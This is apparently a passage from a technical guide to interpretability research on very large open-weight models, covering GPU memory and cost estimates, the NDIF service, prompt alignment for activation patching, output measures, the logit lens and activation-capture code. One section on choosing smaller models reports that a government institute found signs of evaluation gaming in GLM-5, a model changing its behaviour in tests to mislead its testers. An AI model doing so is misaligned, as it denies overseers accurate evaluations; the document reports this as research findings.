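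Kimi K2.5's file size has to be calculated in two parts because Moonshot did not store all the weights at the same precision. The routed experts have 4-bit weights, while Lockwood, in *Kimi K2.5*, lists the attention weights, the shared expert and the first, dense layer as exceptions. NVIDIA (2026) gives the inner width of an expert as 2,048. Each expert therefore has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or 44 million parameters, and 60 layers of 384 experts have 1.015 trillion. At 0.5625 bytes per parameter, the routed experts take up 571 GB. The rest of the model has about 12 billion parameters at two bytes each, which adds 24 GB and brings the total to 595 GB.

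A pruned copy of the model offers a check on this sum. It omits half of the routed experts and keeps the rest bit for bit, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5 REAP50 INT4 W4A16* lists its size as 288.4 GB. The same arithmetic gives 310 billion bytes. The two figures agree if the page counts in units of 2³⁰ bytes, and that difference in units can determine whether a model fits when memory is tight.

vLLM's *Kimi K2.5* recommends eight H200s, or about 640 GB of GPU memory in total. Eight H100s have 640 GB, but the weights leave less than 6 GB free on each, enough for short prompts at best. Eight H200s leave about 67 GB each. Moonshot's own instructions for the related Kimi K2 Thinking, copied in Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*, also give eight H200s as the smallest set-up for the 4-bit weights and a context of 256,000 tokens. The vLLM page labels its configuration "BF16", a 16-bit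 format, which could mislead a planner. A copy with every weight at 16 bits would take 2.05 TB and would not fit. A researcher whose software unpacks the experts to 16 bits while loading them needs at least 26 H100s.

For Kimi K3, dividing the download size by the memory per GPU gives too low a number of GPUs. The download is 1.56 TB, as Willison noted when Moonshot released the weights, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 20 H100s could hold it (1,560/80 = 19.5). Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, used 32. It explains that tensor parallelism has to cut the model into equal parts, so the number of GPUs must divide both the 96 attention heads and the width of 7,168. The largest number that divides both is 32, and the next largest, 16, is too few H100s to hold the model. Splitting the model by layers as well can loosen this rule, but only if the software supports it for that model.

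Some serving software can load much more than an equal share of a model's weights onto each GPU. A user on the discussion pages of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* reported deploying the model on two machines with eight H200s each, where an equal share would be 98 GB per GPU. SGLang put 102.75 GB on each GPU, which left room for a cache of 308,608 tokens. An early vLLM version for K3 put 130.2 GB on each and didn't leave enough room for a usable cache. Doubling the number of GPUs only reduced this to 127.3 GB per GPU. The user suspected that vLLM was copying a large part of the model to every GPU instead of splitting it.

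This is one person's report from the week of the release, and later versions may behave differently. vLLM's *Kimi K3* now lists eight GB300s, GPUs with much more memory, as the minimum on NVIDIA hardware. Before paying for GPUs, it helps to find a report of the same model running on the same GPUs with the same software.

### What runs on several machines cost

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published timings for capturing activations on models of very different sizes. It used vLLM-Lens, its own add-on for the vLLM serving engine, to run three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from a role-playing dataset. Each machine, or node, in the institute's cluster had four H100s.

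The institute ran the larger models on several nodes using pipeline parallelism, in which each node holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next. It split Kimi K2.5 into four blocks of about 15 layers and used tensor parallelism within each node to split every layer over four GPUs. Tensor parallelism exchanges data inside every layer, so it needs the fast links within a machine, while pipeline parallelism sends only the residual vector between nodes, about 14 kB per token for Kimi.

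In the table, the number of GPUs is the number of pipeline blocks times the number of GPUs per block. The last two columns are calculated from the institute's timings.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Nodes | Pipeline × tensor | GPUs | Time (min:s) | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 1 | 1 × 2 | 2 | 1:58 | 0.07 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 1 | 1 × 4 | 4 | 1:56 | 0.13 | $0.26 |
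| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 4 | 4 × 4 | 16 | 3:22 | 0.90 | $1.80 |
| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 745 | 5 | 5 × 4 | 20 | 5:43 | 1.91 | $3.81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 4 | 4 × 4 | 16 | 4:26 | 1.18 | $2.36 |

The price of $2.00 an hour per H100 comes from two vendors. Hyperstack charges $64 an hour for 32 H100s on spot terms, which let the provider take the machines back at short notice. GMI Cloud's *Which GPU clouds support Kimi K2 and the latest open source LLMs* gives the same hourly price for a single H100. Companies advertise their low prices, so a careful budget would allow for more.

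The evaluation cost of a few dollars leaves out most of the expense of probing a trillion-parameter model. The institute doesn't say whether its times include loading the model. Kimi K3 took 13 minutes to start on the user's 16 H200s. If Kimi K2.5 took as long on 16 H100s, starting it would cost about $7, three times as much as the evaluation. Downloading the 595 GB of weights at one gigabit per second would take another 79 minutes, during which the 16 idle GPUs would cost $42. It is much cheaper to download the weights to persistent storage using an ordinary machine and rent the GPUs afterwards.

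Keeping the GPUs on while people write and debug code usually costs more than any of this. Sixteen H100s cost $1,280 for a 40-hour week, while the single H100 that Muse Glimmer needs costs $80.

The table also shows that parameter count is a poor guide to GPU time. GLM-5 has a quarter fewer parameters than Kimi K2.5 but used 60% more GPU time. One likely reason is that its 8-bit weights take up about 745 GB, more than Kimi's mostly 4-bit weights, and the institute spread them over an extra node. The institute ran these timings on the same cluster it used to tune its tool, so other groups may see slower runs.

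### Quantised copies and ordinary memory

A group that is short of GPU memory will probably try a quantised copy first. Meta offers two for Muse Glimmer, a 16.8 GB file for 24 GB cards and a 19.7 GB file for 32 GB cards. Across 15 benchmarks, Meta measured an average accuracy loss of 1.0% for the smaller file and 0.2% for the larger. Researchers have to measure separately how far quantisation moves individual activations, because benchmark scores give little indication of it.

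The file format can be a bigger obstacle than the lost accuracy. Meta made these copies for llama.cpp, a C++ program that ordinary PyTorch hooks cannot attach to. A researcher with a 24 GB card may do better to take the 16-bit release and let a PyTorch library quantise it during loading, so that the hooks still work.

Apple computers can also hold a model of this size, because their processors and graphics units share memory. PyPI's *mlx-lens* describes a tool that captures and steers activations on these computers. It lists a 27-billion-parameter model as needing about 17 GB with 4-bit weights and 54 GB with 16-bit weights. On a laptop chip with 128 GB of memory, the 16-bit version of Gemma 3 27B took about 2.5 seconds to run a forward pass over 32 tokens and a minute to generate 300 tokens. That is slow, but a few hundred patches on short prompts would take well under an hour.

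Kimi is different because Moonshot released its weights in 4-bit form. NVIDIA reports that Moonshot trained K3 with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the model learned to work at that precision. There is no more exact version of the finished K3 to use instead. Copies below 4 bits, however, do differ from the released weights. The smallest copy of Kimi K2.5 in Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5* takes 240 GB and would run on four H100s. It is labeled "1-bit", though it averages about 1.9 bits per weight. I would not publish a claim about Kimi's mechanisms from this copy alone, because it is an open question whether its activations still resemble those of the released model.

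The pruned copy saves memory by removing half of the experts, which is riskier still. According to the Hugging Face page, it keeps 98% of the original's average score on a set of benchmarks. But tokens that would have used the removed experts must go to the remaining ones, so a finding about how the pruned model routes a fact may not hold for Kimi K2.5.

Offloading keeps the weights exact but slows the computation. Some of the weights stay in the computer's ordinary memory, and the software copies them to the GPU when the computation reaches them. If Muse Glimmer runs at 16 bits with about 20 GB of its weights on a 24 GB card, the other 39 GB must be copied to the GPU on every forward pass. A common connection (PCIe 4.0) carries at most about 32 GB per second, so each pass takes at least 1.2 seconds. A patching study with 1,000 passes would take about 20 minutes, which is acceptable, but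 generating a single answer of 500 tokens would take ten minutes because each new token requires another pass. Offloading therefore suits capture and patching on fixed prompts much better than steering.

The difference is smaller for a mixture of experts. Suppose the GPU holds Kimi K2.5's attention weights and other shared parts, and ordinary memory holds the 571 GB of routed experts. Prefill of a 200-token prompt uses nearly all the experts, and copying them to the GPU takes about 18 seconds at the same speed. Each generated token needs only eight experts per layer, about 12 GB in total, which takes 0.4 seconds to copy. Some programs, such as llama.cpp, avoid the copying by doing part of the arithmetic on the main processor. Either approach requires a machine with more than 600 GB of ordinary memory, which is cheaper than eight H200s but not standard equipment.

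### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Groups that can't rent GPUs may be able to share them through NDIF, which also spares them the wait for a model to start.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF around a record of the experiment, which they call an intervention graph. The researcher writes ordinary-looking PyTorch code with the NNsight library. NNsight records each operation instead of running it immediately, including which values the code reads from the model and where it writes new ones, and sends this graph to NDIF. Every GPU that holds a slice of the model receives the whole graph and runs it between the model's own steps. One GPU gathers the results, and NDIF returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. Because the experiment is separate from the loaded model, many people can use one copy of the weights. NNsight also runs on a user's own hardware, so a group can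 write and debug its code on a small local model and then send almost the same code to a large remote one.

NDIF's hardware is modest by the standards of current models. A June 2026 version of its *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200s and six machines with four A40s each. The A40 is an older card with 48 GB of memory. The page shows Llama 3.1 70B and 8B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm". It does not define the labels, but the service presumably loads warm models on request, since the H200 machine's 1,128 GB could hardly hold both warm models at once. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB at 16 bits, and DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take about 671 GB at 8 bits.

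Neither Muse Glimmer nor a Kimi model is on that list, but NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertises deployment on demand, so a user could request one. Muse Glimmer would fit on a single A40 machine with 133 GB to spare. Kimi K2.5 would fit on the H200 machine but take up more than half of its memory. Kimi K3 would not fit there, and Moonshot also sets conditions for hosting it. Because the selection changes, NDIF's *Get Started* refers users to a status page for the full list, which a researcher should check before designing a study around the service.

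Access is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the computing resources are for education and research by people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. The operator of a remote service also chooses which version of a model to run and at what precision, so the researcher should ask for both and record them. The full residual stream for a million Muse Glimmer tokens is 706 GB, which is too large to download conveniently, so it is better to compute the probe scores or averages on the server and save only those.

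The survey that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used to argue for such a service is now dated. They took 184 papers from a 2024 review of interpretability research and compared the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model in each with the scores of the best models available. They estimated missing scores from nearest neighbours. Models that scored below 40% were not far above the 25% expected from guessing on a test with four options. The team put the practical limit for a well-equipped laboratory at about 70 billion parameters, which is consistent with their suspicion that infrastructure limits which models researchers study. However, the survey can't show whether researchers used small models for that reason or for good scientific ones, such as simpler mechanisms or earlier work to build on.

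More than 110 published papers have used NDIF's service or NNsight, according to NDIF's June 2026 page. The page doesn't break the papers down by model size, so the count doesn't update the older finding. Large models are easier to study than they were. The survey's extreme example in 2024 was a 530-billion-parameter model that filled 1 TB of GPU memory at 16 bits. Kimi K2.5 has almost twice as many parameters and takes 40% less memory.

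### Studying a smaller model instead

If a model doesn't fit on the available hardware, the cheapest solution is to use a smaller one. A study of how a network retrieves the city of the Colosseum loses little by this, because small models can also produce the answer. Zahedi and colleagues traced a two-step geography question through Gemma-3-4B-it, which fits on a gaming card. Their findings may not describe how Kimi answers the same question, but the phenomenon exists in both models.

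Some phenomena may not appear in small models. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that GLM-5 showed signs of evaluation gaming, which means changing its behaviour in tests in ways that would mislead the people running them. They also found evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test, in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models. A group that chose a small model to save money could have spent months searching its network for evaluation awareness that wasn't there. Worse, it might have found a direction in the residual stream that separates test prompts from ordinary ones and reported it as evaluation awareness. A linear probe can often find such a direction from differences in wording alone.

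This finding concerns two large models from two companies, and they differ from smaller models in training data and methods as well as in size. A negative result also depends on how hard people looked. We therefore can't conclude that evaluation awareness appears at some number of parameters between 30 billion and 700 billion. Small models also keep improving, so a negative result from early 2026 is not firm evidence about Muse Glimmer, which came out that August. Even so, the finding is reason enough that anyone who proposes a smaller substitute should first show that it does what the study is about.

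That test needs no access to internals and can run cheaply on a hosted endpoint. If a behaviour never appears in n independent trials, its true rate on such prompts is probably below 3/n (95% confidence). After 300 trials with no cases, the rate is likely under 1%, and the model is a poor choice for studying the behaviour. Trials that repeat one prompt with small changes are not independent and provide less evidence.

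Distillation doesn't guarantee that a small model reaches the same output as the large one by the same steps, so findings about one may not hold for the other. A group that can't run the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open would face this problem if it studied Muse Glimmer instead, which Meta distilled from Muse Spark. If the two models differ in number of layers or in width, their residual streams can't even be compared position by position.

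Many groups can develop their method on a small model that shows the behaviour, then rent hardware for a short confirmation on the large one. The weeks of debugging then cost $2 an hour. Confirming the result on Kimi K2.5 might take a day on 16 H100s, which costs about $770. The group should choose the prompts, layers and measures beforehand so that little of that day is spent deciding what to run.

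## Preparing the prompts and reading the logits

A mistake in the prompts of a patching study rarely produces an error message. The model still runs, but the heatmap shows results for the wrong tokens. Researchers can catch most of these mistakes before renting a GPU by checking the prompts on a laptop with just the tokenizer.

### Making two prompts line up

The two prompts in a patching experiment need the same number of tokens, with matching roles at each position. Equal word counts don't guarantee this. "The Louvre is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" both have seven words, but if the tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's does, and "Louvre" into two, the second prompt is two tokens longer. The exact pieces below are only an illustration.

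| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The | Lou | vre | is | in | the | city | of | | |
| Target | The | Col | os | se | um | is | in | the | city | of |

The last piece of "Louvre" is at position 3, and copying its activation to position 3 of the target puts it in the middle of "Colosseum". Copying the activation for "of" from position 8 overwrites the one for "the". Copying a whole layer at once raises an error because the two arrays have different lengths, but copying one position at a time does not, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

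The researcher can fix this by replacing the Louvre with the Eiffel Tower. If "Eiffel" takes three tokens and "Tower" takes one, the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower both fill positions 2 to 5 and both prompts have ten tokens, even though the Eiffel Tower prompt has one more word. If no landmark has the right length, the researcher can count positions from the end instead. The last token of each name and the five tokens after it then line up, but the earlier tokens of "Colosseum" have nothing to be compared with and are left out of the study.

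A simple way to test alignment is to replace the vectors entering the first layer with the source prompt's vectors at every position where the two prompts differ. The model is then processing the source prompt, so its logits should match those of the source run, apart from numerical noise. If they don't, either the positions or the hook is wrong.

Researchers have to repeat the check for each model, because Muse Glimmer and Kimi K2 have different vocabularies. Discarding every pair that fails also shifts the study toward facts the model probably knows best, because names that fit in one or two tokens tend to be common in the training text. A paper should give the number of pairs its authors discarded.

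### Spaces, special tokens and chat templates

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " Rome" and "Rome" are different tokens with different logits. After "in the city of", the model normally predicts " Rome". A researcher who looks up "Rome" instead will find a tiny probability in every run, while " Rome" is near the top of the list of most likely tokens. For the same reason, when a user of the inference engine vLLM forbids a word, the engine encodes it both with and without a leading space.

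A space at the end of the prompt causes a related error. It usually becomes an extra, separate token, and because text split that way is rare in training data, the probability of the right answer falls.

Many models also expect a special beginning-of-sequence token. If both the chat template and the tokenizer add one, the first two token IDs are identical and every later position is off by one. If neither adds it, the prompt starts with an ordinary word such as "The". Many models compute an unusually large vector at the first position whatever token is there, so a sign of the missing token is a vector at "The" many times longer than its neighbours. Both prompts in a pair usually have the same fault, so their positions still line up, but the study then describes how the model handles a kind of input it was not trained on.

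The same special token can make the measurement wrong. If the tokenizer adds it when encoding " Rome", the first token ID returned belongs to the special token instead of the city, so every answer in the dataset appears to have the same ID. Switching off special tokens when looking up answers fixes this, and vLLM's code does the same for forbidden words.

With a chat model, the choice of software interface determines whether the input includes the chat template. SGLang's low-level endpoint takes text or token numbers, and its documentation directs anyone who wants automatic chat templates to a separate, OpenAI-compatible interface. The Colosseum sentence might have ten tokens through one interface and thirty through the other. When a template is used, the model will often begin its reply with "The Colosseum is in", so the city isn't the next token. The researcher can make it the next token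 by starting the model's turn with "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the city is the first word of the turn, the right target is usually "Rome" without the leading space. Some templates also insert today's date, so two prompts prepared on different days can differ without the researcher noticing.

Reasoning models normally begin a passage of reasoning after the template, so the logits at the last prompt position mostly concern how that passage starts. Both cities then have very low probabilities, and the difference between them means little. The example code for *vLLM-lens*, the UK AI Security Institute's add-on, turns reasoning off through a template setting called "enable_thinking". Other models use other names for this setting, and a template generally ignores a setting it doesn't use, so researchers should decode the prompt tokens to check that the change took effect. The finding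 then applies only to the model with reasoning off, because the model may reach its answer differently when it reasons first.

### Keeping the token numbers

Tokenizing a model's output text doesn't always reproduce the tokens the model generated. A model might generate "Colosseum" as two tokens even though the tokenizer would split the word into four. If the researcher saves the text and later feeds it back to capture activations, every token after the word shifts by two positions. By default, vLLM also leaves special tokens and stop strings out of the text it returns, so reasoning markers can be missing when the text is fed back. These errors show up as a different token count or as log-probabilities that don't match those recorded during generation.

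Joining a prompt and an answer as text can cause a similar problem, because the tokenizer may merge characters across the join. Encoding them separately and then joining the lists of token IDs is safer.

Passing token numbers instead of text prevents most of these problems. vLLM's *LLM Inputs* describes a prompt type that is a list of token numbers, and SGLang accepts such a list in its "input_ids" field. vLLM also returns the token numbers of each completion along with its text. Researchers should store these lists with the dataset. Their code should compare the lengths of the two prompts in each pair, list the positions where they differ, and print every token between visible separators. With the stored lists, anyone who repeats the study can give the model exactly the same input, even after the developer has changed the template.

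### Three measures of the output

Once the prompts line up, the researcher needs a number that describes how far a patch moved the output. The usual one is the logit difference between two answers,

LD = z_Paris − z_Rome

where z is a token's logit at the last position. A second is the target log-probability, log p_Paris. The third is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), which compares whole distributions. With p for the probabilities before the patch and q for those after it,

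KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ pᵥ (log pᵥ − log qᵥ)

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. KL is zero if the patch changes no probability and positive otherwise.

The three can give quite different impressions of the same patch. Here is an invented result for the Colosseum prompt:

| | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Rome" | 18 | 14 |
| Logit of "Paris" | 13 | 15 |
| Log of the normaliser | 18.4 | 17 |
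| Log-probability of "Rome" | −0.4 (67%) | −3 (5%) |
| Log-probability of "Paris" | −5.4 (0.5%) | −2 (14%) |
| Logit difference | −5 | 1 |

The logit difference rises by 6 and changes sign, as it would after a successful patch, but "Paris" has a probability of only 14%, and the total probability of tokens that are neither city has risen from 33% to 81%. The patch may have disrupted the model's processing of the sentence more than it changed the landmark's location. KL would capture this disruption because it covers the whole vocabulary, though it doesn't distinguish a shift towards Paris from a shift towards nonsense.

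*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) discusses the trade-offs between measures such as the logit difference. A logit difference can improve only because the wrong answer became less likely. This is a particular concern when the patch goes into a corrupted run (one on an altered prompt), because the model probably already gives the wrong answer a high probability there.

Plain probabilities have a worse problem, because the same change in logits can look large or small depending on the token's starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by 7.4, which raises a token at 50% to 88% but a token at 0.15% to only 1.1%. In an experiment on GPT-2 medium, a small, older model, *How to use and interpret activation patching* found that a modest rise in logit difference around layer 17 appeared as a jump in probability. A researcher who saw only the probability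 curve might have concluded that something special happens at that layer.

The choice of measure can also change where an effect appears to be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, to find where the model recalls facts. It calculated a ratio for how strongly the effects concentrated on the last token of the subject. When the second prompt named a different subject, the ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. When random noise replaced the second prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. The paper also argues that probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely. If the answer's probability is 1%, such a component can lower it by at most one percentage point.

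The logit difference is therefore the best main measure for exploring a model, with the target log-probability beside it to catch cases like the one in the table. Counting how often the answer flips is too coarse for exploration, because a patch that almost flips the answer scores zero. It works better for final confirmation, because people usually care about whether the model answers correctly.

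Studies that average over many prompts often express the change as a fraction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the fractional logit difference decrease,

FLDD = (LD_before − LD_after) / LD_before

with LD taken as the original answer minus the alternative. In the invented example, LD falls from 5 to −1, so the FLDD is 120%. A value of 100% would mean that the patch had removed the preference entirely. The fraction becomes unstable if LD_before is near zero, so researchers should first drop prompts on which the model has no clear preference.

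### When log-probabilities can replace logits

Serving engines usually return log-probabilities, but for a logit difference this makes no difference. Each log-probability is the token's logit minus the same normalising term, log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which drops out when one is subtracted from the other:

log p_a − log p_b = (z_a − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) − (z_b − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = z_a − z_b

In the table, −5.4 − (−0.4) = −5, the same as 13 − 18. This difference is also the log-odds between the two answers, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* points out.

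The result holds only if the log-probabilities come from the unaltered logits. Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T before normalising, which gives

log p_a − log p_b = (z_a − z_b) / T

At a temperature of 0.7, a true logit difference of 5 appears as 7.1. Penalties are harder to undo because they change the logits of only some tokens. vLLM's repetition penalty applies to tokens that have already appeared in the prompt or the output, so it would lower the logit for "Paris" in any prompt that mentions Paris. Top-k and top-p sampling remove unlikely tokens, which makes the difference between a remaining token and a removed one infinite.

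vLLM avoids this by default, since its current engine calculates log-probabilities before any of these adjustments. It has four modes, and a researcher can also ask for the raw logits, or for either quantity after the adjustments. SGLang takes several of its default sampling settings from the model's own files, so the researcher should set the temperature to 1 and switch off penalties and truncation explicitly. On an unfamiliar service, there is a quick way to find out which kind of log-probability it returns. Send one prompt at temperature 1 and again at temperature 2. If the difference between two tokens halves, the service applies the temperature first.

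### What a list of the likeliest tokens can show

A list of the 20 most likely tokens gives exact differences between the tokens on it, but only an upper limit on the value of any other token. Suppose "Rome" has a value of −0.4, the twentieth token has a value of −9, and "Paris" is not on the list. Then the value for "Paris" is −9 or lower, so "Rome" leads it by at least 8.6.

Dropping the prompts in which "Paris" is missing would make the patch look more effective on average than it is, because "Paris" is most likely to be missing when the patch has failed.

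The exact KL can't be calculated from such a list either, because every token in the vocabulary contributes to it. The researcher can calculate a lower bound by treating all unlisted tokens as one. In the invented example, with only the two cities listed, the three terms are 1.74 for "Rome", −0.02 for "Paris" and −0.30 for everything else, so the KL is at least 1.43. The true value could be much higher if the patch rearranged the other tokens. The calculation also requires both lists to contain the same tokens, and after a strong patch the two top-20 lists may differ.

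Calculating an exact KL divergence requires the full logits. For 4,096 positions and a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, about the size of Kimi K2's, 32-bit logits take up 4,096 × 160,000 × 4 bytes = 2.6 GB. Muse Glimmer's larger vocabulary brings this to 3.3 GB. Most patching studies need only the logits at the last position, which take up less than 1 MB in either model. The code example by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues saves the model's whole output and finds the largest logit on the user's computer, but researchers running a patching study on NDIF can calculate the logit difference on the server and download one number per patch.

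### Limits in the software

Both main serving engines let a researcher specify which tokens to score, which solves the problem of missing answers. The names of the settings are easy to confuse.

| Request | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest tokens | logprobs | top_logprobs_num |
| Chosen tokens | logprob_token_ids | token_ids_logprob |
| Positions in the prompt | prompt_logprobs | logprob_start_len |
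| Input as token numbers | prompt_token_ids | input_ids |

vLLM caps the length of the top-k list with a setting called "max_logprobs". The default is 20, according to an apparently automated answer on its forum, *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*. Whoever starts the engine can raise the cap to the whole vocabulary, but the same answer warns that running time grows almost in proportion to the number of values returned. Naming the tokens is much cheaper, and vLLM accepts up to 128 of them per request. That is enough to compare "Rome" with a long list of other cities.

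Recent vLLM releases can score chosen tokens at every position of the prompt except the last, and can force the model to produce a fixed answer while recording the real log-probability of each token. An earlier release has neither option. Any request for prompt log-probabilities makes vLLM recompute the whole prompt instead of reusing stored results, so sharing a long prefix between prompts saves no time.

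SGLang's *Sampling Parameters* gives −1 as the default starting point for log-probabilities, so the engine returns them only for generated tokens. A separate scoring endpoint takes a list of candidate tokens. SGLang can normalise the scores over those candidates alone, so the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris" add up to 100% even if the model gives almost all the probability to other tokens. This changes the target log-probability but not the logit difference, because the normalising term cancels as before. An extra option returns log-probabilities over the full vocabulary.

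A hosted endpoint returns only what the engine's cap and the operator allow. An operator who runs vLLM with its default settings can return at most the 20 most likely tokens, and many operators return fewer or none. The limits vary between companies, and sometimes between models at the same company, so the only reliable check is to send a test request to the exact model the study will use. The researcher should request more log-probabilities than seem likely to be available, because some services reject an excessive request and others shorten the list without warning. The researcher should also check whether the service accepts token IDs. If it accepts only chat messages, the operator controls the template and may change it during the study.

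### Answers of several tokens

"Rome" and "Paris" are probably single tokens in any large vocabulary, but many answers span several. The simplest approach is to score only the first token, which needs no extra computation but favours answers that begin with a common token. A high logit for " New" could reflect New York, New Delhi or New Orleans, and the logit difference between any two of these is exactly zero.

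The alternative is to score the whole answer. The log-probability of an answer with tokens t₁ to tₙ is the sum

log p(answer) = Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

This is the exact probability of that string of tokens. Each extra token can only lower it, so a wordy correct answer can get a lower probability than a short wrong one. The probability of the answer "New York" is also split among "New York City", "NYC" and other forms, and the sum counts only the form the researcher wrote down.

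Some tools divide the sum by the number of tokens to correct for length. According to *SGLang Frontend Language, Structured Generation & Engine Integration*, SGLang's function for choosing between fixed answers does this by default. Dividing introduces the opposite bias, in favor of longer answers. For example, if "Paris" scores −2 and the three tokens of "Antananarivo" score −4, −0.02 and −0.01, the sums are −2 and −4.03, so the model gives "Paris" a probability of 13.5% and "Antananarivo" 1.8%. But the averages are −2 and −1.34, so the function would choose "Antananarivo", because its last two tokens are almost certain given the first and raise its average.

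Researchers can learn less from a patch when the answer spans several tokens. To score such an answer, they append its tokens to the prompt, so after the first piece of "Antananarivo" the model can complete the name from the text alone. Nearly all of the patch's effect will therefore be on the first token. Code that refers to "the last position" will also select an answer token instead of the end of the prompt. Using only single-token answers avoids these problems. When that isn't possible, the two answers being compared should have the same number of tokens and differ in the first one.

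### The logit lens

The logit lens needs the model's unembedding matrix and final normalisation weights to turn a captured vector into predicted tokens. The unembedding matrix takes up 2.7 GB at 16 bits in Muse Glimmer. The normalisation weights are tiny but easy to forget.

In most current models, the final normalisation divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each number by a learned factor. Leaving out the division keeps the ranking of tokens but distorts their probabilities. A vector three times as long makes every logit difference three times as large, the same effect as a temperature of one third. Residual vectors tend to grow from layer to layer, so the model would appear more certain with depth even if the vector's direction stayed the same. Leaving out the learned factors can change the ranking itself. An easy check is to apply the lens to the last layer,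 where it must reproduce the model's real logits.

The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, whose vectors aren't yet in the format that the unembedding matrix was trained to decode. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, call this mismatch basis drift. They cite the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues (2023), which reduces the problem with a learned linear correction for each layer. Learning that correction requires training data, so the tuned lens loses the main convenience of the logit lens, which needs no training.

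Applying the lens while a model generates text is slow. For each new token, the GPU would have to read Muse Glimmer's 2.7 GB matrix once for each of the 52 layers, or 140 GB in total, compared with about 56 GB for the weights needed to generate the token. Storing the full logits of 1,500 tokens at every layer would take 63 GB.

Desai and colleagues avoid both problems by postponing the projection into the vocabulary. Their system wraps the model's layers while the model runs with tensor parallelism and a normal KV cache. At each step, it stores only the newest token's vectors: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the layer. When the text is complete, the system joins the vectors for each layer, applies the final normalisation and unembedding to all tokens in one batch, and keeps only the top few candidates. For 1,500 tokens of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers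 and a width of 8,192, each of the three types of vector takes 1.97 GB.

They tested the system on four GPUs with 48 GB each and compared it with their own reimplementation of an earlier tool, LogitLens4LLMs. On Llama-3.1-8B, the times were as follows:

| Tokens generated | Baseline (seconds) | Deferred projection (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 166 | 4 | 41.5× |
| 300 | 498 | 15 | 33.2× |
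| 500 | 833 | 20 | 41.7× |

The baseline ran at 0.6 tokens per second and the new system at 20 to 25. Much of this gain probably comes from running the model once instead of once per layer, rather than from postponing the projection. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the single pass could account for most of a 41-fold speed-up. A researcher whose code already captures every layer in one pass should expect a much smaller gain. The baseline ran on one GPU according to the paper's text, but on four according to its table.

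No table of measurements supports the other headline figure, a reduction in activation memory of up to 7 times. The paper also seems unfinished. One caption still contains a reminder to replace dummy values, and the steering results include layers 35 and 62 of Llama-3.1-8B, a model that has no such layers. The abstract gives speeds of 20 to 100 tokens per second, but those in the tables range from about 17 to 28.

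The system stores only the newest token at each step, so it can't show how information moves between earlier positions in the prompt, which is the main interest of the Colosseum example. It also calculates probabilities over only the top candidates. The paper's heatmap has three candidates per cell, so their probabilities always add up to 100%, even if their true combined probability in an early layer were 2%. The near-total probability of "United" in the final layers is therefore its share among three tokens, not the whole vocabulary.

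Researchers can save space by storing residual-stream vectors instead of logits. For 1,500 tokens run through Kimi K2.6, the vectors after each of the 61 layers take 1.3 GB in total at 16 bits, while the corresponding logits would take 59 GB at 32 bits. Researchers can then switch off the GPUs that ran the model and apply the logit lens later on a single card that holds only the normalisation weights and the unembedding matrix.

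## Capturing activations

The simplest place to capture activations is Hugging Face's Transformers library, which runs a model as ordinary PyTorch code. Hugging Face (2026) announced support for Muse Glimmer there on the day of its release. The code below keeps the residual vector at the last position of each prompt, after the model's twentieth layer:

```python
saved = []

def keep(module, inputs, output):
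    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved.append(h[:, -1].detach().to("cpu"))

handle = layers[19].register_forward_hook(keep)
with torch.no_grad():
    model(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

Here "layers" stands for the model's list of layers, whose name varies between models. Python counts from zero, so number 19 is the twentieth layer. PyTorch calls "keep" every time that layer finishes and passes it the output, an array of prompts by positions by width. For 64 Colosseum prompts in Muse Glimmer, that is 64 × 10 × 6,656 numbers. The hook takes the activations at the last position and moves them to main memory. The final line removes the hook, which would otherwise keep filling memory on every later run.

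This code can save unwanted vectors in two cases. If the tokenizer pads short prompts on the right to make a batch rectangular, the last position of a short prompt is padding. If the model generates text, PyTorch calls the hook once for the whole prompt and then once for each new token, so "saved" mixes a vector from the prompt with vectors from the answer.

The Transformers library can also return the residual stream without a hook, through the "output_hidden_states" option. Entry 0 is the starting vector, so the output of the twentieth layer is entry 20. In many models the last entry has already passed through the final normalisation, so a logit lens applied to it would normalise twice. The option uses a lot of memory during generation because the library holds all the hidden states until the batch is complete. In tests by Yu and colleagues on an 80 GB H100, it ran out of memory at a batch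 size of 64.

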